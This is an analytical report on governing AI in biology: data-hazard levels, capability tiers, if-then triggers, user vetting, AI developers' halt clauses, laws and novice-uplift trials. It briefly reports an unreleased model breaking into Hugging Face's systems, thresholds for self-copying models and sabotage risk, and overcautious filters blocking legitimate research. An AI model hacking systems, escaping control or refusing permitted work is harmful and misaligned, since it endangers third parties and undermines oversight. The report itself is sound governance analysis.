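All four restricted levels concern viruses, so measurements on anthrax bacteria would fall into BDL-0. The ranking is also based on the assumption that a model learns more from measurements of how a virus behaves than from its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If these predictions keep improving, BDL-1 data will need stricter controls than they have now.

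During a serious outbreak, policymakers would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible. This is sensible because researchers everywhere need the data immediately, but nobody can bring the data back under control when the outbreak ends.

### Review before a model exists

Hanke and colleagues' two triggers are an expected capability of concern and sensitive training data, which they define as data from BDL-1 or above. The second trigger takes less judgement, because developers usually know what is in the training data long before they know what the model can do.

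The review has five parts: the trigger, a risk review, a benefit review, a combined assessment and a set of recommended safeguards. In the risk review, a model scores higher if it is likely to have several capabilities of concern, if they are severe, or if they would work across many pathogens. Reviewers also consider how easily somebody could modify the model. The score rises if the developers trained it on data that only they have, because nobody else could train an equivalent model without that data.

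The risk score also depends on planned openness, so a developer can lower it by offering the model through an API instead of publishing the weights. Early review is useful because a developer who learns of the problem before training can still leave out some data or budget for hosting. By publication, the developer has probably spent the money.

Hanke and colleagues give no formula for the combined assessment, and the obvious one, subtracting risk from benefit, could mislead. A model that scores 9 on both would get zero, as would a model that scores 1 on both, though the first may need every available safeguard and the second almost none. Reviewers should use the combined score to decide whether to go ahead, and the risk score alone to choose the safeguards.

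At a university, the lead scientist would flag the model and a review board would then help. Funders could also require a review when they read the grant application, and companies would use an ethics board. Hanke and colleagues want the process to start as voluntary and, if it proves useful, become mandatory for models that could contribute to a pandemic.

### A table of capabilities

Chan and colleagues rate ten uses of AI in biology. The table below shows five of them.

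| Capability | Tier | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Running automated experiments | High | Human authorisation, isolated protocols, logs |
| Planning gene edits | High | Laboratory authorisation |
| Predicting biological risks for safety purposes | Moderate to high | Limits on who has access |
| Designing proteins | Moderate | Screening of outputs |
| Analysing data | Low | Data governance |

Capabilities that could defeat an existing safeguard or remove human oversight are in the High tier. A tool that predicts biological risks ranks above protein design, even though its purpose is defensive, because someone could reverse it to search for hazards.

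Context can change the tier. Protein design is Moderate by itself, but its tier rises when the user can also order DNA, when an agent carries out the experiments, or when the user is an insider who can get past the usual checks. Chan and colleagues describe the tiers as a rough guide for coordinating safeguards, not a validated score.

Context should be able to lower a project's tier as well as raise it, though they discuss it mainly as a reason to raise it. Read literally, the table puts the GPT-5 project at Ginkgo Bioworks in the High tier because an AI system ran automated experiments, even though the experiments only made a harmless protein. A laboratory that treated the project like work on a pathogen would waste its reviewers' time.

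A second table in the review assigns model developers to evaluate a system before release, cloud companies to enforce access rules, DNA companies to check customers and orders, and laboratories to authorise the critical steps. This division is realistic, since no single organisation controls the whole workflow. But it leaves nobody clearly responsible for assigning the overall tier, which the organisations need to know before they can decide how strict to be.

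### If-then rules

The National Academies proposed that the US Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, watch both data and AI capabilities. For example, if someone collects a certain dataset, the government would start checking whether models acquire the ability that such data could give them. Luhachack and colleagues turned this idea into a table of possible rules, three of which are shortened here.

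| If this happens | Evaluate | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Models predict microbes' traits well from their genes | Whether the predictions extend to traits such as virulence or immune escape | Testing in isolation, review of the data, a risk-benefit assessment before broad release |
| Developers train models on data that AI generated | Whether this improves the models or hides new faults | Labels on the data, stress tests, audits |
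| AI greatly shortens the time from detecting a pathogen to finding a possible treatment | Whether the result is reproducible and safe to use in an emergency | Partnerships and computing access arranged beforehand |

Unlike a stop condition, the rule in the last row responds to good news by helping people work faster.

Luhachack and colleagues acknowledge that the examples do not include validated thresholds. "Predict well" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a test and a score. Berke and colleagues address this by setting risk thresholds for specific hazardous capabilities and matching them with policy responses, including steps that policymakers can take in advance. They argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that current governance cannot respond to new hazards in near real time.

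Specialists at a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly favoured modular if-then frameworks and wanted measurable indicators instead of broad hypothetical scenarios. There may still be time to build these frameworks. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios in August that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed."

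Work on a safeguard has to start well before a model reaches the threshold that requires it. Suppose evaluators test models every six months and a new safeguard takes nine months to build. A capability that appears just after one test could then be in use for 15 months before the safeguard is ready. The trigger should therefore be an earlier sign, such as developers collecting the necessary data, or the safeguard should be built in advance.

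### User tiers

None of the four schemes does much to rank the people who do the work, although some include checks on them. *Know Your Scientist* proposes such checks for biological AI models that run on a host's computers. It borrows from the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify who their clients are and watch for suspicious transactions.

The proposal has three tiers of checks, all of which apply to every user. In Tier I, researchers apply through their institution, which confirms their identity and purpose and takes responsibility for them. Small companies without a suitable office could find an established institution to sponsor them. Tier II screens the model's outputs, and Tier III monitors users over time for behaviour that does not match their stated purpose. Hosts would demand more from an institution before giving its staff access to a model that designs whole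 genomes than to a small protein model.

An influenza vaccine researcher's designs would probably set off the Tier II screen because they resemble viral proteins. A reviewer would see that they fit the declared project and let the work continue. The same designs from someone who had claimed to study mitochondria would lead to a closer review.

Hosts would refuse anyone on government sanctions lists or with a conviction under biological weapons laws. This is a hard stop based on who the user is, in a system that otherwise uses graded safeguards. Hosts would also share a list of users and institutions that have lost access for documented violations, to keep them from moving to another platform. But the proposal leaves appeals to each host, and one mistaken entry on a shared list could shut a scientist out of most major tools. The independent appeal in the data-level scheme would be worth copying.

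User checks should control who may enter a tier, but they should not lower the tier itself. Suppose a project has a one in 10,000 chance of causing severe harm through misuse and the same chance of causing it by accident. If vetting prevents 90% of the misuse, the total risk falls only from 2 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000, because trustworthy scientists can still have accidents. Vetting is also weakest against employees who abuse a genuine position and governments that can set up a convincing front institution.

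### The vaccine project in two schemes

Influenza viruses can cause pandemics in animals and people, so several data levels could apply to the university group's vaccine project. The table compares the data levels with Chan and colleagues' tiers as the project grows.

| Stage of the project | Data level | Capability tier |
|---|---|---|
| The group designs variants on a computer | BDL-1, because the scheme covers predicted structures of viral proteins | Moderate |
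| It orders DNA and measures stability by hand | BDL-2 | Above Moderate, because it can turn designs into DNA |
| An agent runs the same measurements in a cloud laboratory | BDL-2 | High |
| The group also measures how well antibodies bind to each variant | Possibly BDL-4 | High |

The schemes raise their ratings at different steps. Connecting the agent to the cloud laboratory raises the capability tier but not the data level, since the measurements are the same whoever makes them. Adding the antibody test, a routine check that a vaccine protein has kept its shape, raises the data level but not the capability tier, since it hardly changes what the tools can do. Bloomfield and colleagues list antibody binding among their examples of BDL-4 data because a model might learn from such data how a virus could escape immunity.

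The difference affects whether the group may publish its model's weights, which an outside reviewer might otherwise allow. At BDL-4, the group would have to train the model inside a trusted research environment, and Bloomfield and colleagues would bar the export of raw weights for models trained on highly hazardous data. The group could appeal by arguing that a model can learn very little about immune escape from a few hundred stabilised variants. It might also keep the antibody results separate and train the model only on the stability data.

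Each scheme is reasonable for what it classifies, so the group should use the data level to decide who may see the measurements and the capability tier to decide who approves the agent's experiments. Applying the stricter of the two classifications to everything would put a vaccine project under nearly the same controls as work on enhancing a virus.

### Where tiers go wrong

People have to assign projects to tiers, even when the tiers have numbers that make them look objective. Hanke and colleagues suggest an anonymous register of past decisions, which would show where reviewers disagree. They also suggest using two independent reviewers. Suppose each reviewer puts 20% of dangerous projects in too low a tier. If the higher rating always counts and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, only 4% of dangerous projects end up too low. But if each reviewer also puts 10% of harmless projects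 too high, 19% of harmless projects get safeguards they do not need. Quick appeals would reduce that burden.

Scientists also have a reason to classify their own work low. Hanke and colleagues worry that lead researchers may not flag a model if a review could take up their time or jeopardize future funding. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral body to enforce the rules, one that neither funds the research nor opposes it. Quick reviews would also help. Most people will probably accept a higher tier if it means a two-week review, but if it means losing a year, some will look hard for a reason to classify their work lower.

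People can exploit any boundary. If a rule applies to datasets of 1,000 measurements or more, somebody will collect 990 to avoid it. Running totals help within one project, but they do not catch two groups that later merge their data. People can also exploit differences between countries' rules. Kato and colleagues note that no binding global standard requires DNA companies to screen orders and customers in the same way, so scrutiny can depend more on where a customer orders than on the risk of the order. They recommend a shared minimum standard, with training and technical help for countries that would struggle to meet it.

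The hardest problem is risk that appears only when people combine tools. Suppose that, without AI, a person has a 1% chance of producing a workable harmful design and a 2% chance of building it, so the chance of doing both is 0.02%. A design model raises the first figure to 5%, which alone makes success five times as likely. An automated laboratory raises the second to 6%, which alone makes success three times as likely. Used together, they raise the chance of success to 0.3%, which is 15 times the original. If a higher tier begins at a tenfold increase, only the combination reaches it.

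Chan and colleagues therefore recommend testing an agent together with all its tools, including whether people can interrupt it. Luhachack and colleagues suggest asking how close a capability is to physical execution and how much the system does by itself. Both approaches require someone to know about every connection between a model, an agent and an instrument. A laboratory could reclassify the whole workflow whenever someone adds a connection, even if every part already has a tier.

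### What tiers can do that a stop cannot

A stop only separates the work it halts from everything else, whereas tiers also let reviewers spend more time on the riskier projects among those that continue. Suppose an institution has 1,000 projects, of which 900 need no review, 90 need ten hours each and ten need 100 hours each. The reviews take 1,900 hours. Giving every project the strictest review would take 100,000 hours, and the ten dangerous projects would wait in the same queue as the rest.

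Tiers also reward safer choices. A group that hosts its model, drops an unnecessary dataset or keeps a person between the agent and the instruments can move to a lower tier and work faster. A hard stop discourages prohibited work but gives groups no reason to make their permitted work safer.

An institution can learn from work done under safeguards by comparing incidents and near misses across tiers, then tighten or relax the safeguards accordingly. Halting work reveals little about whether the halt was necessary. Learning from incidents is an advantage only where mistakes are survivable. Most tiered schemes still allow work in their top tier, so an institution that adopts one has to write its own stop above it.

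## Thresholds and halts in AI developers' safety policies

Companies that build the most capable general AI models have their own tiers, which classify a model by what it could help people do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy with such tiers in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on GovAI's research blog. These policies affect a laboratory when a model refuses a biology question or when the developer asks users to prove their identity. For the developer, a hard stop would mean not releasing a model or not training it further.

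### Triggers and safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known types of weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

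OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can create a threat from start to finish by itself. The framework covers only harm that would be immediate or impossible to remedy, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

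Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level relevant to biological work if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale.

| Threshold | Trigger | Evidence | Required safeguard | Halt clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significant help for people with basic training | The company's own tests and analysis, with a public risk report every three to six months | Filters on questions and answers, vetting of exempt users, security for the weights | None |
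| Anthropic, novel weapons | The model can stand in for scarce experts | The same | At least the same protections, over a wider range of uses | None |
| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help for novices with a known threat | Capability tests, reviewed by an internal advisory group | Protection against misuse before release, and security during development | No release until the safeguards are good enough |
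| OpenAI, Critical | An expert can develop a new threat, or the model completes the cycle alone | The same | Safeguards during development as well, to a standard that the 2025 text leaves open | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified that standard |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 version | Uplift that adds severe expected harm | Early-warning tests, then a written safety case | Protection against misuse and theft | No general release until a company body accepts the safety case |

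OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools people had in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed baseline is a good idea because each release in a series can look harmless when compared only with the one before.

Anthropic may partly justify a decision to go ahead by citing the risks that other developers' models already pose. If this argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

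These policies are weakest on what evidence would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show this. Its first policy relied on tests chosen beforehand, but the company dropped them in October 2024 because such tests could miss new risks or set off safeguards too early, and because its best tests were changing faster than the board could approve them. These reasons are sensible, but they leave the policy with a trigger and no agreed standard of evidence for it. EcoHealth's growth benchmark had the same fault.

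The policies are similarly unclear about when the required safeguards are sufficient. A critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approves of the direction of OpenAI's measures against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". In practice, a few people inside each company decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. At Anthropic, they are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. At OpenAI, company leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

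### A clause that survived

OpenAI's first framework, a trial version from December 2023, rated a model Critical if it could be connected to equipment and complete the full engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. The current version keeps this clause, including the words "without human intervention", and applies it to any "regulated or novel biological threat".

The consequences of a rating have changed more than its definition. In the first framework, OpenAI scored models after adding safeguards. It could release only models that then scored medium or below, and could continue developing only those that scored high or below. A company under that rule could avoid a halt by adding safeguards until the score fell. Today the rating describes the capability itself, and OpenAI judges separately whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If it decides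 they do, it can release a model that is still rated High, which the first framework appeared to ban. Outsiders can now see both that a model is dangerous and that OpenAI thinks it has the danger under control.

For a Critical model, the framework's table requires a halt to development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. On a literal reading, the halt ends once the standard is written. Another passage fills this gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. A clearer restart condition would combine the two, so that development resumes once the safeguards are in place and tested.

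The words "without human intervention" also make this part of the definition very hard to meet. In the GPT-5 project at Ginkgo Bioworks, people loaded supplies, bought new ingredients and adjusted stock solutions. If a later model could take a dangerous organism through the whole cycle in the same way, with a technician who only moved plates, it would not qualify, even though the technician would contribute almost no expertise. OpenAI might still rate the model Critical under the other part, but only if it enabled an expert to develop something new.

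The clause seems to have had no effect in biology so far. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models it launched on 17 November as High for biological and chemical capabilities.

### What OpenAI did when a model became Critical

OpenAI has had to apply the same wording in cybersecurity, which gives some idea of what a biological halt would look like. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

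Another of OpenAI's unreleased models had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that incident, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company held back its largest planned training run for longer. That run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and stated that its safeguards were good enough for release.

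Development of Astra never stopped entirely. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, and staff reviewed the paused research tasks one at a time to decide which could safely resume. This looks more like case-by-case approval than the halt described in the framework. A possible defense is that the company was writing the missing standard during this work, and that the work which continued already met it. But none of the three posts gives the date the Critical standard was completed, so an outsider cannot check whether the halt ended when it should have under the framework.

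OpenAI began the pauses on the basis of "We cannot rule it out", more than three weeks before the firm rating. Its new monitoring has a similar rule for single incidents. If the software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A biology laboratory could copy this rule almost word for word, because it sets a deadline and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

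OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and it describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from safety measures of this kind.

Halting is in one respect easier for an AI developer than for a laboratory, because a paused training run leaves behind a file, which needs protection from theft but won't die, leak or grow while unattended. The argument that an abrupt stop might itself be dangerous, which is serious for live cultures, therefore hardly applies to training.

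Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework now that models were reaching thresholds mostly written in 2023. OpenAI appears not to have published the new version yet. A company that rewrites a stop condition just after using it for the first time may well improve it, but the disruption the stop caused will also be fresh in mind.

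### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a general promise not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. On 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that removed the promise (Anthropic, 2026).

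The company's main reason is a collective action problem. The world's risk depends on every developer, so if one company stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. A further reason, which Williams and Freund also report, is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause.

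The collective action argument depends on how competitors respond to a pause. Suppose a careful developer's model adds a 2 in 10,000 chance of severe harm, and a careless rival's adds 10 in 10,000. If the careful developer pauses and its customers move to the rival, the rival's risk might rise to 13 in 10,000, more than the original total of 12. If it rises only to 11, the pause has reduced the total risk. Nobody has measured these numbers, and Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

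How much a halt reduces the risk of biological misuse depends partly on whether the developer is ahead of others. Withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is available elsewhere, and the same applies to decisions about releasing open weights.

Anthropic promises in its policy to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. But these promises apply only to models that cross a separate threshold for automating AI research. A Claude model could be the first in the world to cross the threshold for novel biological weapons without triggering either promise. This gap is odd because a pause by one company would do the most good in that case.

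Anthropic's policy commits the company to weaker safeguards than it recommends for the industry at the same threshold. For novel weapons, it recommends security roughly good enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic itself commits only to protections at least as strong as its present ones, which since May 2025 have not had to withstand sophisticated insiders. The company justified that exclusion at the time by saying that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's filters. This reasoning makes sense for known weapons and amateurs, but it is less convincing for novel weapons, where the policy's own example of a threat is a team with millions of dollars.

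Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and a report in which it admits high risk but justifies release will not get the same reaction. Some people lost trust in the company because they had understood the promise to be binding. Other developers modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken them. Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem is really one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

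They were less alarmed than many because the promise always had an exception. In the first policy, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version extended it to any case in which another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, which could easily have become the normal state of the market. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they value the new risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. The company's existing safeguards stayed in place.

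The gain in honesty is real, but the comparison slightly overrates the new policy. A company that makes a promise with an exception still has to invoke the exception in public and defend it, which it would not have to do without the promise. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that in April it added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Every company has that freedom, and it is not a stop condition because it comes with neither a trigger nor a person who must act.

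Outside checks could make up for some of this, but they are limited. A risk report requires independent review only if it covers a model past the research-automation threshold and leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The company might therefore publish a report on a model that is dangerous only in biology without any outside review.

### One model, different users

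The most visible effect of the policies has been graded access. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its announcement describes as the same underlying model. Fable is open to the general public and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos.

The two products have the same capability and differ only in their users and the safeguards around the model. Anthropic can exempt a vetted user from some safeguards without training a second model because much of its protection comes from filters outside the weights, which screen questions and answers. In 2024, the company planned to judge applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefit of their proposed use, with the vetting compensating for the missing filters. Anyone who stole the weights would bypass both the filters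 and the vetting, so both products need the same security.

OpenAI runs two programmes for life scientists. One, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use the company's ordinary models for legitimate biological work once they have provided information about themselves and their plans. The other gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a separate model series for biology and drug discovery. When the first version of GPT-Rosalind appeared in April, applicants had to be working to improve human health, doing legitimate research and maintaining strong security and governance, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

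OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind only to selected business customers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations worldwide have been able to access it since September. This is the kind of staged release described earlier, and OpenAI could reverse it because users never receive the weights.

The university group with the influenza vaccine would probably qualify if it were in the United States, where academic laboratories have their own application route. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that other applicants need a business or enterprise agreement, and that a subscription alone does not give access. A similar group at a university in Ghana would therefore need one of these agreements. Once admitted, either group should keep its own gates and logs, because the developer has checked who its members are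 but not whether their experiments are safe.

### What the law adds

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter requires a developer to define risk tiers and decide whether the risk from a model is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer has to add safeguards and assess the model again, restrict access, or keep the model off the market.

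As written, this is the closest any of these texts comes to a hard stop, and it covers development as well as release. But the developer writes the criteria for what is acceptable, so a developer with lenient criteria will rarely have to stop. The European Commission can check the developer's work, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could take effect within a day for a hosted model, but would come too late for one whose weights are already public.

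In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the European code and California's law. It has risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and a section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The company still bases its own decisions on its Preparedness Framework.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law makes each company's published promises enforceable but sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop. A company may change its promises if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

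Developers have a reason to promise less, because a company that writes "we will halt" takes on a legal risk it could avoid by writing "we will consider our options." Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not necessarily a breach of the law.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties to publish and report. The bill the legislature first passed would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. Neither state therefore requires a developer to halt when a model becomes too capable in biology.

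### Warning levels below the thresholds

The thresholds are far apart. In OpenAI's framework, a model that helps a novice with a known threat is High, and so is one that does nearly everything while a technician loads the plates. An intermediate warning level would let a developer start work on new safeguards early enough.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the cybersecurity threshold refers to automating attacks, but that AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates anything. The same could happen in biology.

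The companies accept the idea of earlier thresholds in some areas. OpenAI treats High capability in AI self-improvement as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the protections that Critical capability will require. Anthropic writes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible for automated research, though it has no biology threshold below the one for helping novices. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. In August 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift, and the company added safeguards without having concluded that the model had reached the critical level.

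The objection is that acting on weak evidence has drawbacks, and there are some examples in Anthropic's own history. Its first policy required stricter safeguards if a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive independently. A year later, the company decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads only to more testing and faster preparation. It also found that testing every three months led staff to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones, so it changed the interval to six months.

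False alarms also affect users. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitoring may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In biology, overcautious filters are most likely to affect researchers who study dangerous pathogens.

The same critic of OpenAI's framework gives another reason to wait. A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it after clear misuse, and small incidents will probably come before large ones. This argument is fair for most kinds of harm but weaker for a contagious pathogen, because the first successful misuse could also be the worst.

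Much of the disagreement goes away if a warning leads to something cheap. Suppose a model that has crossed a threshold would cause $1 billion of expected harm without further safeguards. A warning response, such as outside testing and closer monitoring of accounts connected to laboratories, costs $2 million and prevents 20% of the harm. A halt costs $200 million and prevents 90%. If p is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, the net values in millions of dollars are

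warning: 200p − 2

halt: 900p − 200

The warning response is worthwhile once p exceeds 1%, but the halt is better only above about 28%. At 10%, the warning response gains $18 million and the halt loses $110 million. A developer whose policy offers only the halt would do nothing at 10%, and would have a strong reason to argue that p was low.

Anthropic has already used a response of this sort that takes little effort outside biology. In February 2026, it reported that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a research-automation threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway because it had already promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

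A biological warning level could work the same way. The trigger might be a model that takes a harmless organism through the full cycle with a technician doing only the manual work. The developer would then bring in outside evaluators, start building the safeguards for the next threshold and look more closely at accounts that control laboratory equipment. It should also write down what evidence would cancel the warning, since some early signs will turn out to mean less than people feared, as Anthropic's first autonomy threshold did.

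## Testing whether a trigger fires when it should

A warning level is useful only if its trigger is reliable. The test behind a trigger may not measure the danger, since a model can score well on virology questions without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory. Fixing this requires a better experiment. Even when the danger is well defined, the detector, usually software that screens requests, may miss dangerous cases or halt harmless ones. In that case, the detector should be improved or the response to its alarms should be milder.

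### Three measurements of uplift

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of uplift so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that model how scientists build a virus from a known genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous pathogen. Participants were randomly assigned, 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

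Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but this fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

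The trial was too small for such difficult work. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the actual success rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a huge effect, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

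Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. They report that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times. AI did not help on one set of tasks, for which the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper. They suspect that providing the paper removed much of the work AI would have helped with.

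The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) usually measures a model working alone. Its questions cover practical problems in virology experiments, and an answer counts as correct only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices scored 5.1% on this test with the internet and 27.7% with AI, which put them ahead of the experts.

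### Why the results are compatible

The three studies used much the same models. The novices in both experiments used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and o3 also beat most virologists on the VCT in early 2025. The results differ mainly because the tasks differ. Answering a question about a failed experiment takes knowledge, while growing healthy cells also takes manual skill and the ability to recognise healthy cells by sight. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

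The user matters as well. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but a beginner may not know which details are relevant or notice when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one task. Zhang and colleagues found that language models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. But participants in the laboratory trial who used AI more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells, which suggests that encouraging heavier use would not have been enough.

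A smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had a similar result. About ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work tried a standard procedure in harmless bacteria. Those with an AI model did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Newer models are much more capable than those in the trials. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 57% on the VCT in April 2026. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, found that one unreleased model outperformed every expert in its comparison. ABC-Bench showed that agents now write better robot instructions than experts do.

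Written plans have improved less steadily. In an Anthropic uplift trial, virology protocols that people wrote with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and none was complete. Protocols written with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, but those written with the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so either progress is uneven or the measure is noisy.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with these newer models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had a researcher on the trial, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers launched four leading models during the trial. Laboratory evidence will therefore nearly always describe models that people have already stopped using.

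### From a result to a trigger

| Evidence | What it can justify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model beats experts on the VCT | Further testing, and early work on safeguards | Whether a beginner could use the advice |
| AI makes novices far more accurate on computer tasks | Safeguards on design tools and on the step from design to DNA order | Whether they could build what they designed |
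| A laboratory trial finds no significant gain | Not halting access to the models tested, if access can later be restricted | The effect of newer models, or of AI on experts |
| A laboratory trial finds a large gain | Stricter safeguards for every model at least as capable, or a halt if none are ready | Whether users could also get materials and run the whole project unaided |

A benchmark is more useful for ruling danger out than for confirming it. According to METR, developers could once point to a model's below-expert scores as evidence that it posed little risk. A trigger set at expert level on the VCT would have fired in early 2025 and for nearly every leading model since, so it no longer helps identify which new models need attention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 still includes the VCT in its evaluations for the lower of the company's two weapons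 thresholds. This is reasonable as long as the company uses other evidence to decide what to do next.

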